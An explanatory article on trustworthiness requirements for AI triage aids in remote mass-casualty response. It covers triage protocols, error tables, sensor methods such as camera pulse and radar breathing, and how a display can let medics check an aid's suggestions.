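# Trustworthiness requirements for human-in-the-loop AI decision support in remote medical triage

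## Triage at a distance and the responder's part in it

Triage means sorting casualties by how urgently each needs care when there are too few responders to treat them all at once. An ambulance crew normally does everything it can for each patient, but at a mass casualty incident responders aim for the best outcome for the greatest number and have less time to examine each person. A triage aid is software, together with its sensors, that suggests a triage category or reports findings to the responder. The responder is the medic, paramedic or other person who uses this output to decide whom to treat or evacuate first. In remote triage, sensors on a drone, a ground robot or the casualty's body collect information before anyone can reach the casualty. Stand-off sensing means measuring a person's condition from a distance, without touch.

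In a hypothetical case, an explosion in a covered market injures about forty people. Two medics have reached the police cordon but must wait there while officers search for a second device. A drone with a camera and a loudspeaker goes in first, and within a few minutes its operator has pictures of most of the casualties. Some are walking about, one man sits against a wall talking to the woman next to him, and several people lie still. How much the medics can conclude from these pictures depends on what they would have learned in person.

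### How responders sort people on foot

Once inside, the medics would begin with primary triage, a quick sort on the spot. Secondary triage refines or corrects the result after some initial treatment, at a collection point or on the way to hospital. The UK has a separate tool for each stage. The National Ambulance Resilience Unit's *Ten Second Triage (TST)* (2023) describes the first, which police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews have been able to use since April 2023. It doesn't require them to count pulse or breaths. Health staff at the collection point then use the second, NHS England's *NHS Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT)*, which does require counting. For instance, a breathing rate outside 12 to 23 a minute puts an adult in the top category.

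The two most important triage protocols in the United States are START and SALT. START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) dates from the 1980s. A responder checks breathing, circulation and mental status and assigns the patient one of four colours in under a minute, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*. SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport) came from an expert committee, which concluded in *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008) that no existing system had enough evidence behind it to serve as a national guideline, and combined parts of several.

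In SALT, the responder first shouts for people who can walk to go to a named place, then for the rest to wave. The responder goes first to those who do neither and to anyone with obvious uncontrolled bleeding, then to those who wave, and last to the walkers. University of Rochester Medical Center's *SALT Triage Handout* uses a flowchart to set out four questions for the responder to answer about each casualty. Does the person obey commands or move purposefully? Is there a pulse in the limbs? Is the person free of breathing distress? Is major bleeding under control? If every answer is yes, the category is green for minor injuries and yellow for anything more serious. If any answer is no, the category is red, or grey if the person is unlikely to survive with the resources at hand.

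The example injuries in this table come from ASPR TRACIE's *Triage During a Mass Casualty Incident*, training material from a US government information service.

| Category | Colour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (UK: P3) | Green | Minor injuries | Superficial wounds |
| Delayed (UK: P2) | Yellow | Needs treatment but can wait | Stable abdominal wound |
| Immediate (UK: P1) | Red | Needs life-saving care now | Blocked airway |
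| Expectant | Grey, in SALT | Alive, but unlikely to survive with current resources | Profound shock |
| Dead | Black | No breathing, even after a responder opens the airway | |

Whether a patient is classed as grey depends on the incident as much as on the injury. The SALT committee pointed out that thirty victims with four ambulances is a different problem from thirty victims with sixteen. If more crews arrive, a patient with the same wounds may move from grey to red, and a picture of the patient would not show the change.

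### What a camera cannot supply

A drone can manage the opening step of SALT fairly well, since a loudspeaker can carry the commands and a camera can record who walks and who waves. The individual assessment is harder. The man against the wall closely resembles a practice case in NARU's guidance. He is not walking, has no severe bleeding and is talking, which so far makes him P2. The responder then has to search the skin of his neck, chest, armpits, back, abdomen, groin and buttocks. In the practice case, the patient has stab wounds in his back that a camera in front of him would miss, and these make him P1.

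NARU's trainers ask whether the casualty is talking *normally*, not just making a sound, because confusion can be an early sign of head injury or internal bleeding. In another of their cases, a woman is lying on the pavement after being hit by a large vehicle. Her eyes are open and she is breathing, but she stares and says nothing, and that silence makes her P1. On video without sound, she might appear calm and awake.

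A responder also uses touch to check the pulse and the airway. The pulse stands in for blood pressure, which takes too long to measure when there are many casualties. The responder must open the airway by hand before checking for breath, then look, listen, and feel for movement between the breastbone and the navel. An unconscious person with a blocked airway may start breathing once it is opened. A drone overhead may record only a still chest, and it cannot open the airway to distinguish a blockage from death.

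Specialists share these doubts. Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues (2021), in *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones*, asked fifteen experts about a drone triage procedure. All fifteen considered drones a valid option for the first stage of a dangerous incident, but only ten agreed that a drone allows individual assessment of the injured, which fell short of the study's threshold for consensus. After watching simulated footage, only half rated a drone as useful for detecting the breathing of an unconscious person. These are opinions, but they come from people who had published on drones in health care and were unlikely to be hostile to the technology. The researchers also cite measurements showing that assessors misjudged breathing in about 30% of people lying on their backs, and 36% of those lying face down, when a small drone hovered above them. When the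 drone landed on the body, assessors were right in at least 96% of cases.

One of the experts said that a drone lets you suspect a category but not rule one out. The procedure is similarly cautious and gives people who appear dead a violet code, which means that a responder must reassess them in person.

Being able to walk is also a weaker sign of safety than it looks. A paramedic quoted in Mayo Clinic's *Mass casualty triage guidelines revised* (2021) notes that someone with a gunshot wound to the chest may still walk, and would get a green tag under START. Under SALT, responders therefore assess walkers last but do not assume they are lightly injured. Any triage category can also go out of date. NARU suggests repeating triage about every 15 minutes, so if the police hold the medics at the cordon for twenty minutes, the drone's first findings are already due for a check.

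### Undertriage, overtriage and the table that counts them

Undertriage means giving a severely injured casualty too low a priority, which harms that casualty because treatment may come too late. Overtriage means giving a lightly injured casualty too high a priority. It does that casualty little harm, but it harms others who needed the medic, the ambulance or the operating theatre.

Studies disagree about how much harm overtriage does. Frykberg and Tepas (1988), in *Terrorist bombings. Lessons learned from Belfast to Beirut*, reviewed 220 incidents and found that the death rate among the critically injured rose with overtriage. Across the major bombings, overtriage accounted statistically for about 85% of the variation in that rate. A later computer simulation, *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?* (2007), found that more overtriage could raise deaths, lower them or have a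 mixed effect, depending on its cause. In every scenario, the number of critical patients per staffed treatment place mattered more than overtriage. The bombing data show a correlation, and the simulation rests on assumed treatment times, so neither settles the question. The simulation does give a reason to judge overtriage against the care available, because when two medics are treating forty people, every needless red tag takes up time that critical patients need.

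A confusion matrix is a table that keeps the two errors apart by counting, for each true category, how many cases the model assigned to each category. The same table works for people following a protocol. *Does START Triage Work?* (Kahn, Schultz and Miller, 2009) includes one for a 2002 train collision in California. It compares the colours that paramedics assigned at the scene with what hospital records later showed about 148 patients.

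| Category by hospital outcome | Tagged red | Tagged yellow | Tagged green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Yellow | 14 | 9 | 3 | 26 |
| Green | 6 | 59 | 55 | 120 |

The correct tags, 66 of 148, lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right (2, 9 and 55). The three patients to the right of the diagonal were undertriaged, and the 79 to its left were overtriaged. The overall accuracy of 45% is a poor summary of the table because a protocol that sent dozens of dying people to the back of the queue could have the same accuracy.

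The "true" category in such a table also depends on the standard researchers choose. Kahn and colleagues counted a patient as red if the record showed certain urgent treatments or findings, such as a blood transfusion or help with breathing, within six hours of arrival, and as yellow if the patient otherwise stayed in hospital for at least a day. The SALT committee had noted a year earlier that the field has no accepted measure of a correct triage decision. A different standard would put some of the 148 patients in different rows.

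### Who decides: three arrangements

In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments*, Umlauf, Remley and colleagues (2025) expect that large wars and disasters will require responders to make complex triage decisions repeatedly, and they see AI support as one possible way to ease that burden. They call for research on it and do not claim that it already works. Its usefulness depends heavily on how the work is divided between software and responder.

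The software may do no more than locate people. (The DARPA Triage Challenge, a US military research competition, gave separate awards for finding casualties and for rapid triage.) In the market, the software would put forty marks on a map and leave every judgement of priority to the medics. This counts as human in the loop, which means that a person must make or confirm the decision before it takes effect. The software can still do harm, because nobody makes a decision about a casualty it fails to find.

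The software may also suggest a category, which a medic confirms or rejects. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a British system of this kind for the battlefield. It combines drone video with readings from a chest sensor and sorts casualties into low, mild or severe injury. A person makes the final decision, so this too counts as human in the loop. So far the system is mostly a design. The published experiments measure how well the software recognises injuries acted out by cadets, and the researchers leave more developed human supervision and integration with the medics' work for later.

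If the software ranks the casualties unaided and stretcher teams follow its list, no human is in the loop. This is still true if a supervisor watches a screen and can step in, because the ranking has already taken effect by the time they do.

In practice, suggesting and ranking can be hard to tell apart. A medic who approves forty suggestions in a minute, without being able to check any of them, meets the definition of human in the loop but adds almost nothing. To confirm suggestions meaningfully, the medic needs the reasons for each one, time to consider them and a practical way to refuse.

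### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system that evidence can support. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) finds this distinction in both philosophy and psychology, and finds that both trust and trustworthiness are specific to a task. A medic may reasonably trust the drone to find people but not to sort them. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) ties trustworthiness to a "contract", which states what the system can be relied on to do, and calls trust warranted only when it results from the system's actual ability to do that. On that view, a medic who trusts a good aid because its screen looks professional has unwarranted trust, even if no harm follows.

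START comes close to a case of trust without trustworthiness. By 2009 it was used almost everywhere in the United States, although Kahn and colleagues found little research to support its use. At the train crash, it sorted fewer than half the patients correctly. It may still suit some tasks, since both critically injured patients got red tags and red-tagged patients reached hospital about an hour sooner than the others. But START was widely trusted well before anyone had checked its results against patient outcomes after a disaster.

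The opposite case, trustworthiness without trust, could arise in the market. The drone's loudspeaker might tell a bystander to press hard on a bleeding wound. This is sound advice that could save a life, but it achieves nothing if the bystander hesitates. Some of the experts whom Álvarez-García and colleagues consulted doubted that people would trust a message from a device enough to follow it.

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) calls the two mismatches misuse, when trust exceeds trustworthiness, and disuse, when trust falls short of it. Persuading medics to trust an aid more would reduce disuse but increase misuse, unless the aid deserved the extra trust.

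### Requirement, evidence and assurance

A requirement states what a system must achieve, precisely enough to tell whether the system has failed. Evidence consists of observations that bear on whether the system meets the requirement. Assurance is justified confidence that the system meets the requirement in the conditions of use. An assurance argument, also called a safety case, explains how the evidence supports a safety claim and states the conditions under which the claim holds.

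The train crash study contains the first two in simple form. The study's requirement, set in advance, was at least 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity for every colour. Sensitivity is the share of patients belonging in a category who were placed in it, and specificity is the share of patients not belonging in it who were kept out. The evidence was the 148 records. No colour met both thresholds. Red had a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 77%, while green had a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 89%.

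Even better percentages would not be enough for assurance. The perfect score for red is based on two patients, with a statistical uncertainty range of 16% to 100%. None of the patients were children. By coincidence, a disaster drill was due to start within two miles about an hour after the collision, so crews were already prepared to triage mass casualties. An assurance argument would have to include such facts in its operating conditions, which state the range of scenes, casualties and users for which the evidence holds.

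The records also show that paramedics did not always follow the protocol. They gave yellow or red tags to seven patients described in the notes as walking at the scene, though START assigns walking patients to green. For most of the other errors, it was unclear from the study whether the protocol or its use was at fault. The same difficulty applies to a drone aid whose suggestions a medic must confirm. Tests of the software alone cannot show how often the medic and the software together would put patients in the right category.

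## How a remote triage aid turns sensor data into a priority

A remote triage aid finds a person, keeps track of who is who, measures signs such as pulse or bleeding, combines them, and suggests a triage category. Each step works only with what the previous step passed on, so an early mistake can reach the medic looking like a sound result.

Two systems show different ways to turn sensor data into a priority. ATRACT, a British design for battlefield triage, learns from recorded examples how video and chest-sensor readings relate to injury. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University system that combines the outputs of separate detectors using probabilities that medical experts helped to set.

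| Step | ATRACT | Carnegie Mellon system |
|---|---|---|
| Find the person | Drone video | Drones and four-legged robots with colour and thermal cameras |
| Keep track | Re-matches people by position and path | Groups observations of the same casualty from different robots |
| Measure | Movement from video; heart rate, breathing, posture and movement from a chest strap | Nine signs, each from its own detector, without touch |
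| Combine | A neural network trained on examples | A network of expert-set probabilities |
| Output | Low, mild or severe injury | A value for each of the nine signs |

Either system's output can mix observed findings, which a sensor measured on this casualty, with inferred findings, which the software filled in from other signs or from general medical knowledge.

### Finding people and telling them apart

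ATRACT finds people with YOLO, a widely used family of detectors that draw a box around each person in a video frame. The standard version did poorly on drone footage because it had been trained mostly on ground-level pictures, so Ahmad and colleagues retrained it on their own aerial footage, which included groups and partly hidden people.

A detector can still miss someone. In one Carnegie Mellon field run, the robots never located one of the nine casualties, so there were no findings for that person. Example pictures from Team Chiron, the university's entry in the DARPA Triage Challenge, show how this can happen. Only the legs of a casualty in a car are visible, and smoke hides another casualty's body. A thermal camera gives a much clearer outline through the smoke.

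Heat and shape can also mislead. In *First responders' experiences with major earthquakes in Türkiye* (2025), a rescuer recalls spending four to five hours on what looked like a baby on a drone's thermal camera but was a teddy bear warmed by the sun. The rescuer wanted sensors for breathing, heartbeat or movement as well. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests how much time a false find can waste. A missed casualty is harder to correct, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look again.

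Once the software has found several people, it must tell them apart. When ATRACT's cadets crossed paths, or one left the picture and came back, the tracker could swap or change their identity numbers. ATRACT pairs each person's video with that person's chest sensor, so a swap would combine one cadet's limp with another's heartbeat. The researchers repaired the sequences by matching bounding boxes on position and path smoothness. They report no error rate for this repair.

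*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler rule in a University of Pennsylvania system for the same competition. The drone calculates where each person is on the ground. A new detection within two metres of a known casualty gets that casualty's number. The ground robots apply the same limit when they arrive to examine someone.

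A two-metre limit is a sensible allowance for positioning error when casualties are scattered across a field. In the market, though, the man against the wall and the woman next to him would probably be given the same number, and her normal breathing could end up in his record. A smaller limit would separate them, but it would also record one person as two whenever the position estimate drifted.

### Reading a pulse from video

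Each heartbeat sends blood into the skin, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. Remote photoplethysmography uses a camera to record this change, which the eye can't see. The software finds the face, averages the colour of the forehead and cheeks in every frame, and searches those averages for a rhythm in the range of human heart rates.

On a drone, shaking and changing light alter the colour far more than the pulse does. Mösch, Barz and colleagues (2023), in *For Heart Rate Assessments from Drone Footage in Disaster Scenarios*, treat the recorded colour as a sum:

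recorded colour = weighted known disturbances + pulse + remaining noise

The known disturbances include the drone's speed, the camera's angle and the colour of the eyes and nostrils, which changes with the light but carries no useful pulse signal. The software estimates how strongly each disturbance affects the recorded skin colour and subtracts that effect. If a disturbance rises and falls with the pulse, the subtraction also removes part of the pulse signal.

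Mösch and colleagues tested camera-based pulse measurement from a drone on 18 healthy volunteers who sat still, with clean skin, five metres away. Gusts pushed the drone up to 80 cm out of position. Of the 36 recordings, 12 were unusable, six because the camera lost the face for too long and six because the face was overexposed. In the rest, the typical error (the root mean square) was 14.3 beats a minute, and about 95% of the errors fell within 28 or 29 beats either way. A displayed pulse of 100 could therefore mean a true pulse anywhere from about 72 to 128. The researchers argue that triage requires only knowing whether the pulse is above or below a threshold. With errors this large, the measurement can show that reliably only when the pulse is far from the threshold.

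Real casualties would be harder to measure because blood and dirt can cover their skin, and they may be face down or turned away. Darker skin reflects less light, which tends to make the readings less accurate, and most of the volunteers were white. Movement and daylight affect accuracy even without a drone. In *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System* (2025), errors were lowest in people at rest, highest during intense exercise, and higher in natural light than in studio light.

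The Pennsylvania team tried this technique on a ground robot and rejected it because it often took about 45 seconds per reading and frequently failed without a clear view of skin. The team also tried a ready-made neural network. Its readings often looked reasonable compared with those from a chest belt, but further analysis suggested that it tended to output 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the true rate was.

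A normal pulse reading that barely depends on the casualty is more dangerous than a blank. Someone whose heart is racing from blood loss would appear to have a normal pulse, and the number would look like a real measurement. Tests on resting volunteers could easily miss the fault, since many of them do have a pulse in the seventies. Testers need people whose heart rates are well outside the normal range to expose it.

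### Reading breathing and heartbeat by radar

Radar measures movement of the chest. It sends out radio waves and compares them with the echo. When the chest moves, the echo travels a slightly different distance and returns at a different point in its wave cycle, or phase. Jing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Remote Life Sensing for Search and Rescue*, give the phase change for a radar on a hovering drone as:

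phase change = (4π / wavelength) × (chest movement + drone movement)

The drone's radar has a wavelength of about 4.1 cm, so one millimetre of chest movement shifts the echo's phase by about 18 degrees. Drone movement shifts it by the same amount per millimetre, and a hovering drone drifts much further than a millimetre. Grass blown about by the rotors is also a problem, because its echo covers the same range of frequencies as breathing and heartbeat.

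Jing and colleagues first correct for the drone's drift. They then separate the remaining signals statistically, which is possible because the grass echo resembles random noise and breathing does not. In tests with a person lying still and facing the antenna, breathing-rate accuracy fell from 98.5% at two metres to 93.2% at five, and heart-rate accuracy fell from 98.4% to 90.2%.

Breathing produces weaker signals at multiples of its own rate, and the software has to filter these out to find the heartbeat. This was a complication even in the grass test, an easy case, because the person took about 18.7 breaths a minute, and four times that is almost exactly the true heart rate of 75. The estimate was 78, which is close enough for triage, but with a restless casualty, the filter could remove the wrong signal.

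Clothing is less of a problem for radar than for a camera. Earlier work showed that radar waves pass through fabric, and *Measuring multi-site pulse transit time with an AI-enabled mmWave radar* (2025) tested radar through layers of clothing. Movement is harder to deal with. In the same study, shaking a leg caused the largest timing error, probably because the movement spread through the body. In *Non-contact Vital Signs Detection in Dynamic Environments* (2025), one method could not recover the signal while a person 60 cm away swayed slightly. A second person walking nearby also disturbed the readings, more so the closer they came.

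The radar's angle to the chest also matters, because radar registers only movement towards or away from it. In *ActiveVital* (2026), a home robot that turned its radar to face the chest squarely cut its heart-rate error from 13.6 to 2.2 beats a minute. Rubble or a parked car could prevent a rescue robot from doing this.

The Pennsylvania robots use a loudspeaker to ask casualties to keep still during the radar reading. This is reasonable, but someone who is confused, agitated or struggling for breath may not comply, and in SALT each of these is a reason to consider a red tag. The readings are therefore likely to be worst for the most urgent casualties.

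The team also measured breathing with a thermal camera, which detects the temperature of exhaled air around the nose and mouth. This method handles movement better and agreed with a chest sensor about 90% of the time. It needs a clear view of the face and surrounding air that is noticeably cooler or warmer than the breath, so it would fail on a very hot day.

No single sensor works everywhere, so designers add a fallback. In the first year, the Pennsylvania system reported breathing from radar if it could. Otherwise it used the neural network, which again tended to output an average rate. If the radar failed to measure a casualty lying side-on to it, the system could therefore report a normal breathing rate. An average rate would not put an adult in the top category of the UK's Major Incident Triage Tool, so this error makes undertriage more likely.

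### Recognising injuries in pictures

Unlike wounds, breathing and pulse produce a physical signal that engineers can describe in an equation. To detect wounds, the newer systems use vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The Pennsylvania system prompts its model with short yes-or-no questions about two views of each casualty, and a single yes is enough to record an injury. Hughes and colleagues trained the model on about 500 people and manikins with simulated wounds. Its accuracy was 79% for head injuries but 48% for severe bleeding. For bleeding, the team instead used a separate image classifier, which reached 50.5%, about the accuracy of random guessing between two answers.

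In one of Team Chiron's examples, a model mistook an amputated leg and the blood around it for the head. In another, it mistook smoke for blood on the torso. The team now uses one model to locate the body parts before a second model judges the injuries, and adds thermal images to help rule out things that only look like blood. The second model can still misjudge a wound on a leg that was located correctly.

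### ATRACT: combining video with a chest strap

ATRACT avoids many of these difficulties by measuring vital signs directly. Each cadet wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement, and transmitted the data up to 300 yards. However, people must put the strap on before they are hurt. An army could issue straps to its soldiers, but the shoppers in the market would not be wearing them.

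The software combines the two sources by late fusion: it processes each one separately and joins the results near the end. One branch of the network condenses the cropped video of a person into 512 numbers, and the other condenses the strap's readings over time into 128. The software joins the two lists end to end, and a final layer calculates a score for each of six actions. Four represent injury (arm injury, head injury, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two do not (crawling and running).

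None of the 640 numbers has a medical meaning of its own, so a medic can't inspect them to tell whether a suggestion came from the way someone moved or from a fast pulse. The researchers provide saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output, but these cover only the video.

The cadets were healthy and only acted out their injuries, so the training data did not show how a real injury affects the pulse. Injuring them to collect better data would have been unethical. To supply the missing data, the researchers used a generative model, which produces new data resembling the data it was trained on. They trained it on MIMIC, a database with records from over 90 intensive-care patients.

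During training, the model learns to compress a patient's readings and clinical label into a small set of hidden values, then rebuild the readings from those values and the label. After training, the researchers could enter a cadet's readings with a label such as "bleeding" and get back readings more like a bleeding patient's. MIMIC has no labels for the acted injuries, so the researchers substituted bleeding for arm injury, brain injury for head injury, and cardiac arrest for walking then collapsing. They left the other three actions unaltered.

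This substitution can represent the average difference between the vital signs of healthy and seriously ill people, so it is useful for checking that the software can use that difference. With the altered readings, the accuracy of the team's own network rose from 71.4% to 85.7%, but three of the four other video networks they tried did not improve.

The substitution cannot show what vital signs a soldier with an arm wound would have. Many arm injuries hardly bleed, and people collapse for many reasons other than cardiac arrest. Intensive-care patients are also already being treated, whereas ATRACT is meant for the first minutes after an injury.

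More seriously, the network has little information from which to learn the difference between mild and severe injuries, which its output is supposed to express. In a real casualty, a worse wound tends to change both movement and pulse. But in ATRACT's data, the researchers' label determines the change in pulse, and an acted scratch and an acted severed artery would both be labelled "bleeding".

The network might also learn to recognise traces of the generator instead of signs of illness, because only three of the six actions have generated readings. If the test recordings were altered in the same way, this would improve the score without helping any real casualty. The researchers checked the altered readings and found that their averages were closest to those of the intended patient group. This shows that the generator can imitate bleeding intensive-care patients, but finding out whether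 wounded soldiers resemble those patients would take recordings from real casualties.

### Carnegie Mellon: combining signs with expert probabilities

The Carnegie Mellon team also lacked data from real incidents, but it turned to experts instead of generating readings. Its Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect related signs, with a table of probabilities for each sign. If an arrow runs from head trauma to eye opening, the probability of closed eyes depends on whether there is a head wound. Head trauma is then a "parent" of eye opening. The probability of any complete set of findings is the product of one term per sign:

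P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This factorisation keeps the number of probabilities manageable. Even if all nine signs had only two possible values, a full table of their combinations would need 511 separate probabilities. With the arrows, a two-valued sign whose two parents are also two-valued needs only four.

Three experts, each with more than ten years in emergency medicine, described how the signs relate. The engineers converted these descriptions into probabilities and then asked the experts to challenge the result. Strong links, such as severe bleeding after a leg amputation, got 0.8 to 0.95. Moderate links, such as abnormal speech after a head injury, got 0.4 to 0.6, and weak links stayed close to the baseline.

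Suppose a robot detects a head wound but cannot see the patient's eyes. Given the wound, the network assigns a 70% chance that the eyes are closed, so "closed" is the most likely value. This finding is inferred because no camera recorded the eyes.

The network can also work in the other direction, estimating the chance of a head wound from closed eyes. This illustration assumes that 30% of casualties have a head wound and that 20% of those without one have their eyes closed. Among 100 casualties, 21 would have both a head wound and closed eyes (70% of 30), and 14 would have closed eyes but no head wound (20% of 70). If a robot detects only that a casualty's eyes are closed, the chance of a head wound rises from 30% to 60% (21 of 35).

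These calculations assume the detector is right. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* that separate teams supplied the detectors without confidence values, and that the network treated each label as certain. Suppose a "head wound" label is right only 60% of the time. With the same illustrative figures, the chance of closed eyes would then be 50% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2), not 70%. The 2026 paper describes the labels as uncertain evidence in one place, but its discussion confirms that the current version treats them as direct evidence.

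### More answers, and more wrong ones

The team tested the system in two DARPA field runs with 20 simulated casualties, a mix of volunteers and manikins. Each casualty had nine signs, which made 180 possible answers in total.

| | Detectors alone | With the Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong | 30 | 75 |
| No answer | 125 | 9 |
| Total answers given | 55 | 171 |

The network gave many more correct answers, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 46% to 56%. But wrong answers also rose from 30 to 75, an average of about four of the nine signs for each casualty the robots found. The nine remaining blanks match the nine signs of the casualty the robots never located.

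Rusiecki and colleagues describe this as a rise in "reliability" from 31% to 95%. They define reliability as the share of signs for which the system gives an answer, right or wrong. The figures also leave out a third run, in which a hardware fault before the start prevented the team from collecting consistent data.

The results are best for the two most urgent signs, severe bleeding and respiratory distress, where the network added a combined 17 correct answers and only three wrong ones. Most of the extra errors concerned wounds and alertness. The detectors had given no answers for head trauma, torso trauma or movement, so the network inferred all 57 of its answers for these signs, and 34 were correct.

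It is hard to tell how much medical reasoning contributed to those 34. If most of the casualties had no head wound, a system that always answered "normal" would also do well on head trauma. The researchers compared their system with random guessing, which is easier to beat. It would be more informative to compare it with a system that always gives the most common answer for each sign.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how the medic uses the answers. A medic who sees a blank for "eyes" has a reason to check them, but may not check if the aid wrongly reports "open". Marking which findings are inferred could reduce this risk while keeping the benefit of the extra answers. Rusiecki and colleagues also warn that a small error in one detector could grow as it passes through the network, though they did not observe this in their tests.

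The results also fell well short of the team's hopes. Team Chiron hypothesized in its 2025 slides, *Human-Machine Teaming for Stand-off Triage*, that AI-based triage might have an error rate of 5%, against 15% for people working alone. In the field, 44% of the answers about individual signs were wrong, although the figures can't be compared directly because the slides don't define the error rate in detail.

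### From findings to a category

The last step turns the findings into a priority. Hospital records are an attractive basis for this because they are plentiful. *ARTEMIS* (Senthilkumaran, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot dog that walks up to a person, asks about symptoms and assigns one of five urgency levels. Its classifier, trained on emergency-department records from Yale, had a reported accuracy of 74% overall and 99% for the most urgent level.

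The 99% figure needs careful interpretation because only about 0.1% of the roughly 268,000 usable records, or a few hundred patients, belonged to the most urgent level. To balance the levels, the researchers created artificial records by blending similar real ones until each level had well over 100,000. Nearly all the records in the most urgent level were therefore artificial and derived from those few hundred patients, and the researchers caution that this level may not be representative.

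The classifier also takes vital signs as input, but the robot did not collect them. It relies on spoken answers in English, which an unconscious person cannot give. The choice between grey and red must depend on how many ambulances are available, which a hospital's urgency levels do not take into account.

ATRACT's last step, from action to injury level, is less developed, since the published tests do not score the three levels that a medic would receive. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* that this version of the drone will not be deployed. The last step can therefore still be tested before anyone depends on it.

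A correct category can also arrive too late. The first Pennsylvania system sent its images to a single base station, which needed up to 30 seconds per casualty, so analysing the forty people in the market could take 20 minutes. The second version does the analysis on the robots, but they still send results only when the radio link is strong. The medic sees a coloured icon on a map for each casualty. The pulse reading used for that icon may come from ten seconds of data recorded several minutes earlier, and the casualty may have got worse since.

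## What a responder must be able to see to judge the aid's advice

A coloured icon on a map shows a medic what the software concluded, but not whether the conclusion is sound. Engineers often call a model interpretable when a person can understand how it arrives at its output. That definition may suit someone with an afternoon to study the model, but a medic at the market cordon who goes through forty icons in ten minutes has 15 seconds to judge the advice about each casualty.

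### A working test

To be interpretable enough, a display must let the responder tell, in the seconds available, what the sensors observed, what the software inferred, what went unobserved, how certain and how recent each finding is, and what would change the suggestion. It must also lead responders to reject wrong advice more often than they would without the display, because one that carries all the right information could still fail if the type were too small or the responder never looked at it.

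*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it helps the person verify the advice, not just understand it. In five of 29 tasks from published experiments, a person and software together clearly outperformed either one alone, and in all five the explanation made it possible to check the advice. Fok sorted the experiments after their results were known, so this supports the theory but doesn't prove it.

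In Fok's main example, software reports that a maze has a way out and marks the route, which a person can trace with a finger far faster than they could have found it. Tracing the route can confirm that there is a way out, but a marked route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Triage has the same asymmetry. A close-up of a leg in a pool of blood lets a medic confirm severe bleeding at a glance, but no picture can confirm that there is no bleeding unless it shows the whole body. The medic therefore can't rely much on a report of "no bleeding found" without knowing which side of the casualty the camera captured.

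In another version, the maze has three exits and the software identifies the nearest. Fok expects that showing only the route to that exit would help little, while showing the shortest route to each exit would help a lot. Nobody has tested this, but triage involves the same kind of comparison. A medic deciding which of two patients should go first needs to see both patients' findings in the same format.

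A trial report has to include how many right suggestions medics reject as well as how many wrong ones, because medics scared by a display into rejecting everything would catch every error. Suppose the aid is right about 30 of the 40 casualties and wrong about 10. With icons alone, a medic rejects two of the wrong suggestions and one of the right ones. With a fuller display, the medic rejects six wrong suggestions and three right ones, catching four more errors but also rejecting two more good suggestions.

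It also has to score the category the medic finally chooses. Fok imagines two people who can always tell whether the software is right, though it is right only 10% of the time. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%. With the software, they reach 82% and 55%. Both reject all the bad advice, but they then have to rely on their own judgement.

### One casualty on two cards

Suppose the man against the wall is casualty 17, and a metal fragment has gone into his back, where the drone can't see it. These two cards are hypothetical. The first reads:

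**Casualty 17: yellow (delayed). Confidence 88%.**

The medic can accept or reject the suggestion but has no basis for rejecting it. The percentage doesn't help much. It could be the network's raw score or the share of similar suggestions that proved right in testing, and the medic could use only the second to estimate how often to expect an error. The medic couldn't learn from either one that the patient's back is hidden.

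The second card makes the same suggestion.

| | Casualty 17: yellow (delayed) |
|---|---|
| Observed | Sitting up and talking (video and sound, 1 minute ago). Breathing 22 a minute, probably 20 to 24 (radar, 4 minutes ago). No heavy bleeding on the front of the body (video, 1 minute ago). |
| Inferred | Eyes open, because he is talking. |
| Not seen or measured | Back, buttocks, armpits, pulse. |
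| Would change it to red | A penetrating wound to the back or chest. Breathing above 23. Confused speech. |

The medic can now see two weak points in the aid's yellow rating. The breathing rate is four minutes old and may already be over the limit of 23 breaths per minute, so the radar should measure it again. Nobody has looked at the patient's back. Through the drone's loudspeaker, the medic asks the woman next to him to check it, and she finds blood on his shirt. The medic rejects the rating without knowing how the software weighs its evidence.

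An observed finding can still be wrong. One of Team Chiron's models mistook an amputated leg for a head, and such a card would have listed that error under "observed". A small picture beside each visual finding would let the medic catch such errors. A radar reading has no picture to check, so the medic depends on an error range engineers established beforehand.

A responder at a cordon also can't read every sign for every casualty, since nine signs for each of forty casualties make 360 entries. The card should first show the findings that could change the category, with the rest one tap away. The drawback is that the designers must decide in advance which findings matter, and they may be wrong about an unusual casualty.

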